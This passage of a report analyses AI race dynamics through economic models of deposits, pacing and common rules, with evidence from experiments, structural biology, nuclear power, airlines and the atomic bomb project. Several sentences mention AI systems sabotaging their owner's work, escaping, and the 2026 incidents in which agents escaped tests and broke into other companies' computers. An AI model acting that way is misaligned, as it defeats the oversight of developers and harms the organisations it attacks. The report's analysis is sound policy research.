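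A smaller deposit would stop some races. In the example, any deposit above $125 billion would make the $100 billion prize not worth taking. Even a deposit of that size would use up most of the cash and credit that Anthropic had before its share sale. The catastrophes that worry people most would also cost far more than the $300 billion in the example. Tan concedes that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends deposits mainly for disasters that people would survive.

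Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the runner-up in the example were guaranteed 48 percent of it, neither firm would gain by deploying too early. Neither would have to pay anything in advance, but the winner would have to keep its promise once it had become powerful enough to break it.

The size of the deposit needed also depends on what triggers the penalty. Tan wants a firm to lose its deposit if it deploys an AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. But in the calculation, the firm loses it only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If an uncertified firm were certain to lose its deposit, $240 billion would have the same effect as $600 billion in the example. Either way, someone has to be able to tell a safe AI from an unsafe one before it is used. The rule would also have to cover internal use, because an automated AI researcher could do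 its most dangerous work before its owner had any reason to apply for a certificate.

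## When rivals would slow down: the economic models

Rivals who would all prefer a slower race can't always get one. It depends on what each would do if it were sure the others were holding back. The two tables below show the points one side earns, and its rival faces the same table.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays more whatever the rival does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
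| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Both sides race and get 2 points each, although both could have had 3 if they had both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side does best by breaking it.

In a trust dilemma, racing is still the best answer to a rival that races, but holding back is the best answer to a rival that holds back:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
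| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Both outcomes are stable here, so the two sides can reach the better one if they trust each other enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the first set of numbers in *Against racing to AGI* to represent a view they reject. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the second set, from *The Manhattan Trap*, describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence.

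If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this kind of reasoning that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the required probability depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. If that outcome is worth −70 instead of 0, the required probability rises to about 90 percent. A government that expects superintelligence to leave it at a rival's mercy would probably choose a value closer to −70 than to 0.

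The level of danger determines which table applies. In the earlier example, winning is worth $100 billion and a catastrophe costs each side $300 billion. Suppose two racing sides are equally likely to win, the loser gets nothing, and nobody gains or loses if both hold back. Below a 14 percent risk of catastrophe, both sides are better off if both race than if both hold back. Between 14 and 25 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 25 percent, building the AI has a negative expected payoff even if the other side holds back, and they are in a trust dilemma.

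### Why analysts disagree about the race between states

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes both dilemmas in one model. The three work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Their model produces a prisoner's dilemma only under certain conditions.

Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gains A and the other gains a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, c, which represents the added danger. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

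(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, the gain is 20. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost is 10, but if it is 30, they are in a trust dilemma and could both hold back. Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because it will bear the shared cost either way, so that cost cancels out of its decision. Tan relies on the same cancellation to argue that a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone.

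Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. The countries can then agree to develop normally and respond to any breach by accelerating permanently. This threat works best when AGI is far away. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, the race lasts 20 rounds on average, and a cheater has a lot to lose. If the chance is 50 percent, it lasts only two, which leaves little time to punish a cheater. Restraint is therefore easier to arrange early, and it works only if each country can tell when the other has cheated.

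The main disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is about whether the prize and the danger can be considered separately. Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Katzke and Futerman argue that whatever makes the prize enormous also makes the race extremely dangerous, in three ways:

- **War.** If superintelligence would let one country defeat another's nuclear forces, the country that is behind has a reason to attack its rival's data centres first. It might not attack if it doesn't understand the stakes, but then there is no race to win. It might not know about the project, but such large sites are hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.
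- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat any military could also defeat its owner's. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, which would leave the least time to learn how to control it.
- **Power at home.** The few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. A democracy could win the race and stop being one.

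This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race to superintelligence for military dominance. It is a weaker reply to companies, which can gain a great deal from being first without threatening anyone's survival. For example, OpenAI could take most of Anthropic's customers without giving Anthropic a reason to attack a data centre.

Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But frontier developers use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and do research, so even after satellites had found a data centre, inspectors would still have to find out what its chips were doing.

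Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that winning might not bring dominance, since the losers could catch up or join forces. They also point out that a country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. In 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun. That view is harder to hold about companies now that OpenAI has set a date for an automated AI researcher and Anthropic tells investors it must build such a system to compete.

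### A safety line that keeps moving

The tables treat racing as a single decision, but developers can speed up or slow down at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that watch each other and adjust their speed.

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety line marks how much capability people know how to handle, and it advances at a steady speed g, below full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the line. While it is above the line, there is always a chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and that chance may grow as the leader gets further ahead.

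A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both follow the safety line, they grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster. Following the line pays at least as well as racing if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the disaster rate from racing, averaged into a single constant. The right side is the profit growth that firms give up by slowing down.

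Suppose the safety line moves at half of full speed, so g is 0.5, and α − β is 0.1 a year. Profits then grow by about 10 percent a year if both firms race and 5 percent if both pace themselves. The cutoff is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so pacing is the better choice if racing carries a disaster risk of at least about 5 percent a year.

Racing stops being stable above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. This cutoff depends on α but not β because a firm can't stop a determined rival from racing. A firm that slows down gives up part of its own growth and still suffers from the rival's progress. If g is 0.5 and α is 0.3, the higher cutoff is 0.15.

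| Effective hazard in this example | Which outcomes are stable? |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5 percent a year | Only racing |
| 5 to 15 percent a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 15 percent a year | Only pacing |

In the middle range, the firms face a trust dilemma. Both earn more if both pace themselves, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout. In cases like that, a small reward might be enough to get the leader to slow down.

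Below the lower cutoff, the firms have no dilemma because racing is more profitable for both, though everyone else may disagree with that choice. Firms in this example would accept a disaster risk of 4 percent a year, which adds up to about one in three over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so their model shows when pacing is profitable for the firms, which is a much lower standard than when it is good for the public.

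Firms that are far above the safety line may not be willing to wait for it to catch up. Suppose the disaster risk is 10 percent a year anywhere above the line, and firms value profits 15 percent less for each year of delay. With the same growth rates as before, two evenly matched firms would pause if they were less than about 1.6 years of full-speed work above the line. If they were further above it, the pause would take more than three years, and they would rather keep racing. An agreement that would work today could therefore fail if the firms put it off.

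Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the line moves at 80 percent of full speed, the lower cutoff falls from 5 to 2 percent a year. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that the line advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Some supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need to study the most capable models. If so, the line would slow down when the firms do. It could instead speed up if the firms gave their spare chips to safety researchers. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on which of these happens.

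### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing works in this model because each firm expects that if it cheats, the other will start racing. That threat is weaker when rivals see only the models a company releases.

Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, which lets a firm race in secret until the delay runs out. If the firm cheats for a year while its rival follows a safety line at half speed, it gains a lead of half a year's full-speed work. The rival then races too, but it never catches up because neither firm can exceed full speed.

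With the growth and discount rates used above and a disaster risk of 10 percent a year, pacing can last despite a delay of almost six years. The longest workable delay falls to about one year at a 6 percent risk, and to about six months at 5.5 percent. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the delay is too long, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would prefer to pace themselves but each would cheat.

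One remedy is to let outsiders see unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to this, for instance by hosting evaluators from METR. If an evaluator reports a sudden jump in capability, the rival has time to respond, which makes cheating less attractive.

Secrecy is probably a bigger problem with an automated AI researcher than it is in the model. In the model, a hidden AI earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. But an automated AI researcher could speed up its owner's work from the first day of internal use, and could sabotage that work or escape before any rival knew it existed.

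### Three labs and a common rule

Gan also estimates how much a common rule could achieve, using the earlier scenario in which three racing labs take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

The three labs go so fast for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Each is also competing for the prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 2.5. Against two evenly matched rivals, that raises its chance from 33 to 55 percent.

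To compare the two, Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the world before a lab accepted it. The answer is a reduction in total hazard, the sum of the monthly disaster rates, of

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the two parts are 0.75 and 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent in total. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint profits, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough. The labs would still wait a month longer for their money, but none would lose ground to a rival or ignore any of the danger to the others.

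| Scenario with three labs | Share of computing spent on capability | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

If the common rule also made every lab use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

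The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest between labs achieves 91 percent of that reduction if it is done first, but only 39 percent if each lab already has to count all the danger it creates. The contest's average share is 65 percent, and the other third or so comes from the hazard externality, the danger that labs create but don't count. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

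In the 69-month case, labs would nearly halt work on capability, spending less than a thousandth of their computing on it. They would still make progress, mainly because Gan assumes that their supply of chips keeps doubling every six months, which amounts to almost 3,000-fold growth over 69 months. It is hard to see who would pay for those chips if the models barely improved. The rule that adds at most a year is more realistic, but still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

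One lab acting alone achieves much less. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The lab that slows down still faces the danger from its rivals. A voluntary promise by all three would not last either, since each could gain by breaking it. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

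More surprisingly, the labs would slow down just as much if they immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, so each lab would bear the full danger of its own work. Gan notes that real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out that published methods would help anyone who wanted to build an ownerless AI, and that person might not care about the prize or the danger.

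### Where these numbers come from

The model's main inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which based them on judgement. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability, then calculates how strongly the contest would have to reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore gives a possible reason why real labs would race this hard, but no evidence that they do.

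If the period is shortened from 18 months to less than about 13, no strength of contest can explain why labs would settle on 50 percent. With so much danger concentrated in so few months, going faster also shortens exposure to it, so labs prefer either to race at full speed or to almost stop. Forecasts for the length of this period have medians between 9 and 18 months, so the problem could easily arise in practice.

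The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe from racing is below about 12 percent. Labs would then spend more than half their computing on capability even without a contest, to get their profits sooner. The contest matters less as the danger falls. In Gan's calculations, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap when the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, 35 percent of it when the chance is 15 percent, and none of it at the limit of about 12 percent.

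The median estimates of 5 to 10 percent in the earlier surveys of AI researchers are below that limit. The surveys did not cover a full-speed race, which is presumably more dangerous than average. But anyone who believes those estimates has little reason to think the contest is the main problem. At that level of risk, labs would race because they are impatient and ignore most of the danger to others, so a rule that only made the prize depend less on speed would do little to slow them.

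### Knowing how close a rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the highest score always wins, a race can become more dangerous when all competitors know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck to the race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and find that this knowledge can also make it safer.

As before, a country's score is its capability minus its safety level. But a higher score now only improves its chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. If a country tied with its rival cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52 percent at a decisiveness of 1, and to 65 percent at a decisiveness of 6.

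Knowing how close a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the leader feels secure and the other sees little hope of catching up. If they learn they are close, they take more risks to get ahead. This second effect is strong only when decisiveness is high, meaning that cutting corners is likely to decide the race. In the example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of each country's position makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

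Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely claimed to be mass-producing long-range missiles. The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. These cases make the theory easier to understand, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

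Decisiveness tends to rise as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew whether extra effort would help. By 1942, scientists were much more certain, and governments spent heavily to speed up the work. If AI follows this pattern, publishing test scores was safer a few years ago than it will be when developers know exactly what they still need to build an automated AI researcher.

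This seems to conflict with the case for showing unreleased models to outsiders. The difference is whether rivals can respond to each other's choices. Emery-Xu and colleagues have each country choose its safety level once, so it can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* keep watching each other, so they can also use information to punish cheating. Publishing close scores could therefore make things worse if there is no agreement, but secrecy is the bigger danger once there is one. Developers could get much of the benefit of sharing information and avoid much of the harm by letting an inspector confirm that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, without announcing who is ahead.

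### What would settle the disagreement

In these models, developers are much more likely to hold back if they can see that their rivals are doing the same, and one developer's restraint is a poor substitute for a common rule. The models differ on whether self-interested developers could keep an agreement without being forced to. The answer depends on a few quantities that researchers could try to measure.

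The first is how much a lead is worth. In Gan's scenario, it makes the difference between a 75 and a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. It may also be the easiest to estimate, because AI companies know how many customers they gain when they release the best model and how many they lose when a rival overtakes them. If customers switch back and forth within weeks, being first is worth less than the race models assume, at least until one company's automated research puts it permanently ahead.

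Researchers would also need to know how fast profits grow with capability. The example above assumed 10 percent a year to keep the arithmetic simple, but the real figure may be much higher. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. If racing raised profits at that rate, the lower cutoff would be about 1.2 a year instead of 0.05. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months is a rate of about 0.9 a year, so even that much risk would not make pacing profitable. The comparison is crude, because revenue is not profit, better models caused only part of the growth, and revenue cannot grow twelvefold every year for long. But it suggests that pacing is hardest to sustain during a boom.

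Outside evaluators could measure the delay between building a model and releasing it if companies let them see every important model. The speed of safety research is harder to measure because it has no agreed unit, so nobody can say whether safety research is advancing at half the speed of capability or a tenth.

The chance of catastrophe is the hardest input to measure, and the choice between racing and slowing down depends heavily on it. If profits grow at 10 percent a year, a developer who expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over several decades should race, while one who expects a 75 percent chance within 18 months should slow down even if its rival doesn't. Leaders with such different beliefs would struggle to agree on a pace even if they fully trusted each other.

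## How people behave in races: experiments and other fields

Economic models show what developers would do if they weighed costs and benefits in a particular way. There is much less evidence on how people actually behave when a rival is close. The best evidence comes from biology, where scientists who fear being beaten finish sooner and do worse work. But competition does not seem to have harmed safety in nuclear power. One experiment imitates an AI race directly, but its title overstates its results.

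### Two players and a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people race each other online. The results supported neither of the two predictions they had registered before collecting data: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's appetite for risk would affect how often they played unsafely.

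Each player played a company racing one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

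Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The table compares what each player could expect to earn, in units, with what people did from the second round on.

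| Maximum risk | Earnings if both always play Safe | Earnings if both always play Unsafe | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, both players would have done far better by always playing Safe, yet more than half of their choices were Unsafe. These choices may have been reasonable, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat someone who never makes one, and in a nine-round game it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

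Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. This group chose Unsafe more often, but 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference in choices was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

After both predictions failed, they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Among players who were roughly level with their rival and had just played Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). For a player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe, that is a rise from 50 to about 65 percent.

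The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. It gives a coefficient of only 0.282, or about 1.3 times the odds, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from how risky a pair was overall, rather than from one player reacting to the other.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. Players who were one step ahead had about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but only when both players had just played Safe. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance without an adjustment for each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction, with leaders more likely to choose it again. The data support the claim that people copy a reckless rival better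 than they support the paper's title.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition caused their behavior. People playing alone, with the same rewards for speed, might have chosen Unsafe just as often. Adding a group of solo players would be cheap, and it would show whether competition itself makes people less safe, which is the most important question for AI.

A setback also hurt only the careless player, and losing the race fully protected a player from it, so losing on purpose made sense in the 90 percent group. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who opens with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind and can expect about 17 units, while one who plays Unsafe from the start can expect about 7. In an AI race, coming second would not protect a company from a catastrophe caused by the winner's AI.

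Finally, the players were members of the public competing for a couple of pounds. Executives have far more at stake, and they have weeks to think and colleagues and lawyers to consult.

### Scientists who fear being beaten

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists racing for credit they cared about. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which also records how well each structure fits the experimental data. This let Hill and Stein measure the quality of the work separately from its importance, which is impossible in most fields.

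Nobody can directly observe how threatened a scientist felt, so Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein's structure, using what was known about the protein beforehand, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of this prediction) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Teams were about 60 percent more likely to race each other on the promising proteins. Scientists finished those structures about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

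Important proteins might be harder to work on, but adjusting for the size of the protein, which predicts difficulty, made little difference. For a better check, Hill and Stein used the roughly one-fifth of structures that came from publicly funded "structural genomics" groups. These groups aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, so they have little reason to care about being first. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, quality should fall just as steeply in their work, but it fell less steeply. The difference between the two kinds of team, 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the field to below about two-thirds of it.

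They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. Some were told that a rival team was almost certainly doing similar work, and others that this was unlikely. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six checks. A survey of more than 8,000 researchers found similar answers in most of the other fields it covered. People may not do what they say in a survey, and only about one in ten of the structural biologists replied, but random assignment rules out the worry about difficult proteins.

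Hill and Stein also found that structures scientists had actually raced to finish were completed faster than others but were not clearly worse, which fits less neatly. They argue that scientists often fear rivals who don't exist and miss ones who do, so whether a race took place is a poor guide to the pressure people felt. That is reasonable, but it means the finding on quality rests on indirect measures of competition.

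Scientists rush to publish first even though those who come second keep much of the reward. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their own. The pressure to rush should be much greater if the first automated AI researcher puts its owner permanently ahead.

In biology, later teams redid many of the poor structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Unlike a poor protein structure, which sits in an archive until somebody improves it, an AI trained in a hurry can act on its flaws before anyone fixes them, and can pass them on if its job is to build its own successor.

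### Reactors and airlines

Competition between companies that already have a product can work differently. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers expected the new owners to save money by neglecting safety.

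Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. The estimates are imprecise because accidents are rare, but they suggest fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power and less radiation exposure for workers. The reactors that were sold also produced more electricity, so the safety improvement did not come from running them less.

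Hausman attributes this to the profit that owners stood to lose in a shutdown. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market each day of operation was very profitable, and a safety problem could close the plant for months. Under the old system, a utility had less to lose because it could recover much of its cost from customers even during a shutdown.

The improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods. This made the effect on emergency shutdowns much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The more cautious conclusion is that safety did not get worse after deregulation, but even that contradicts the view that competition always makes dangerous work more dangerous.

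Two of Hausman's caveats matter a great deal for AI. The data cover small failures, so they don't show whether a meltdown became more or less likely. The incentive also depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep profiting from a reactor with a known fault.

Evidence from aviation suggests that a shortage of money may affect safety more than the number of rivals does. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, examined 1,628 accidents and incidents involving American airlines between 1990 and 2014. They were somewhat more common when the market was less concentrated, but this could easily have been chance. A 10 percent rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8 to 9 percent more accidents. Airlines also broke more workplace safety rules after fuel prices rose, which suggests that managers were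 cutting costs. The link between fuel prices and accidents is a little fragile, because it does not appear at delays shorter than three months.

If the same is true of AI, a developer whose revenue stalls while it keeps paying for computing could be more dangerous than a richer developer with more competitors.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes a broader review of deregulation in American airlines and railways and British nuclear power. The review found no evidence that deregulation caused widespread safety lapses, and the long-term safety records of the airlines and railways improved afterwards. The reviewers were more concerned about how quickly companies reorganised, because changes in management and staffing can weaken safety habits. Frontier AI developers are changing faster than any of those industries did.

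None of these companies was in a race in the sense used here. A reactor owner gains no lasting advantage by generating electricity a month before a competitor, and an airline cannot take the whole market by skipping maintenance for one summer.

### The bomb that might have burned the sky

The American atomic bomb project was part of a real race, with a possible risk to everyone. In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists in Berkeley to work out how to design a bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the explosion would be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere.

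The history is more complicated than Polborn's story, in which Arthur Compton accepts a calculated risk of slightly under three in a million. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Hans Bethe checked Teller's work, soon found unjustified assumptions in it, and judged that a bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer still took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Compton in person.

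The figure of three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, after interviewing Compton. Bethe rejected the figure in 1976, insisting that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probability. Teller and two colleagues wrote a formal report concluding that a self-spreading reaction was unlikely, but it is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test. They still recommended further work.

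The episode is a better example of a handful of people settling a question that concerned everyone alive than of people knowingly accepting a small chance of ending the world in order to win. The physicists investigated the danger, and those who understood it best were satisfied that it wasn't real. But they worked in secret, and no outsider could check their calculations.

Germany had a similar worry. Albert Speer, its armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control. In 1942, Germany gave up on building a bomb during the war, for several reasons, including time and cost. The Americans didn't know this and kept racing.

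Late in 1944, Allied investigators found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leader who learns that its rival is far behind can relax. But by then the project's leaders had other reasons to continue, above all the war with Japan. An AI company that learned it had a two-year lead might also find other reasons to keep going.

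Checking whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere took a few physicists a short time, so the case is weak evidence about whether people in a race will accept a long delay for safety. Bethe could also settle the question with physics that was already fairly well understood, whereas nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether an automated AI researcher will pursue the aims its developer intended.

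### Playing at being OpenAI or China

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. They decide what to research, whether to cooperate and how to respond to crises, and facilitators rule on what happens next. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered more than many players had expected, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model.

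These games are weak evidence of how real developers would behave. The designers built their own beliefs about AI into the rules, so races in the game may end badly only because the designers expect them to. Facilitators influence each outcome and later report the patterns. Players know that the exercise is about AI risk, and they lose nothing if their imaginary company goes bankrupt. No comparison group plays under rules that reward speed less.

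Role-play is more useful for finding moves that a model leaves out. For example, someone playing an intelligence agency would quickly think of theft or of a government taking over a company during the race, but economic models in which developers choose only a speed or a level of safety include neither possibility.

### How much carries over to AI

The evidence differs most in what people gained from speed, who would suffer from carelessness, and whether researchers could compare more competition with less.

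| Evidence | Reward for speed | Who carelessness would hurt | Comparison with less competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-player experiment | A £2 prize | The careless winner | None |
| Structural biology | Scientific credit | Later researchers, who could redo the work | Groups with little need to be first |
| Nuclear reactors | None for being first | The owner and, in a bad accident, the public | Reactors that stayed with regulated utilities |
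| Airlines | None for being first | Passengers, crew and the airline | Changes in the market over time |
| Atomic bomb | Military advantage | Everyone | None |
| Intelligence Rising | Success in a game | Nobody | None |

No row in the table combines a large prize for arriving first, a danger to everyone and a proper comparison. Structural biology comes closest to the race to build an automated AI researcher. In both, small teams of specialists work partly in secret, worry about rivals they cannot see, and decide for themselves when the work is good enough. The structural biology results are good evidence that this kind of pressure leads capable, well-meaning people to rush. We cannot use them to estimate how much danger the rushing adds, because there is no way to convert 0.4 standard deviations of protein quality into a chance of catastrophe.

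The reactors are a better guide to unattended agents that companies sell than to AI they use internally. An agent that deletes a client's files costs its developer money quickly, as a shutdown costs a reactor's owner. Like the customer pressure in Tsoy's model, this incentive to prevent failures disappears when an AI is for internal use, where the developer may gain more by continuing than by stopping to investigate. The nuclear result would apply there only if a regulator could take an unsafe AI offline while it was still inside the company.

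Nothing here bears much on an ownerless AI. A person who releases one on purpose may have no rival and no business to protect.

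## How AI developers have behaved under competition

Competition has clearly changed what AI developers promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written safety commitments that depend on how careful their rivals are, and Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause partly because rivals might not pause too. It is harder to show that competition caused the accidents of 2026, when AI agents escaped their tests and broke into other companies' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both held models back to their own disadvantage.

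These companies are competing for an enormous prize, unlike the players in a £2 race. But nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without rivals close behind it. The best evidence is a company's own statement that it acted because of its rivals, especially if the admission is embarrassing. Timing is weaker evidence, since people also make mistakes when they aren't in a hurry.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

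Frontier developers usually publish a document describing how they will handle severe risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of these promises are voluntary, so a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards before release for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and also during development for a model that could open up entirely new routes. But OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

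OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day.

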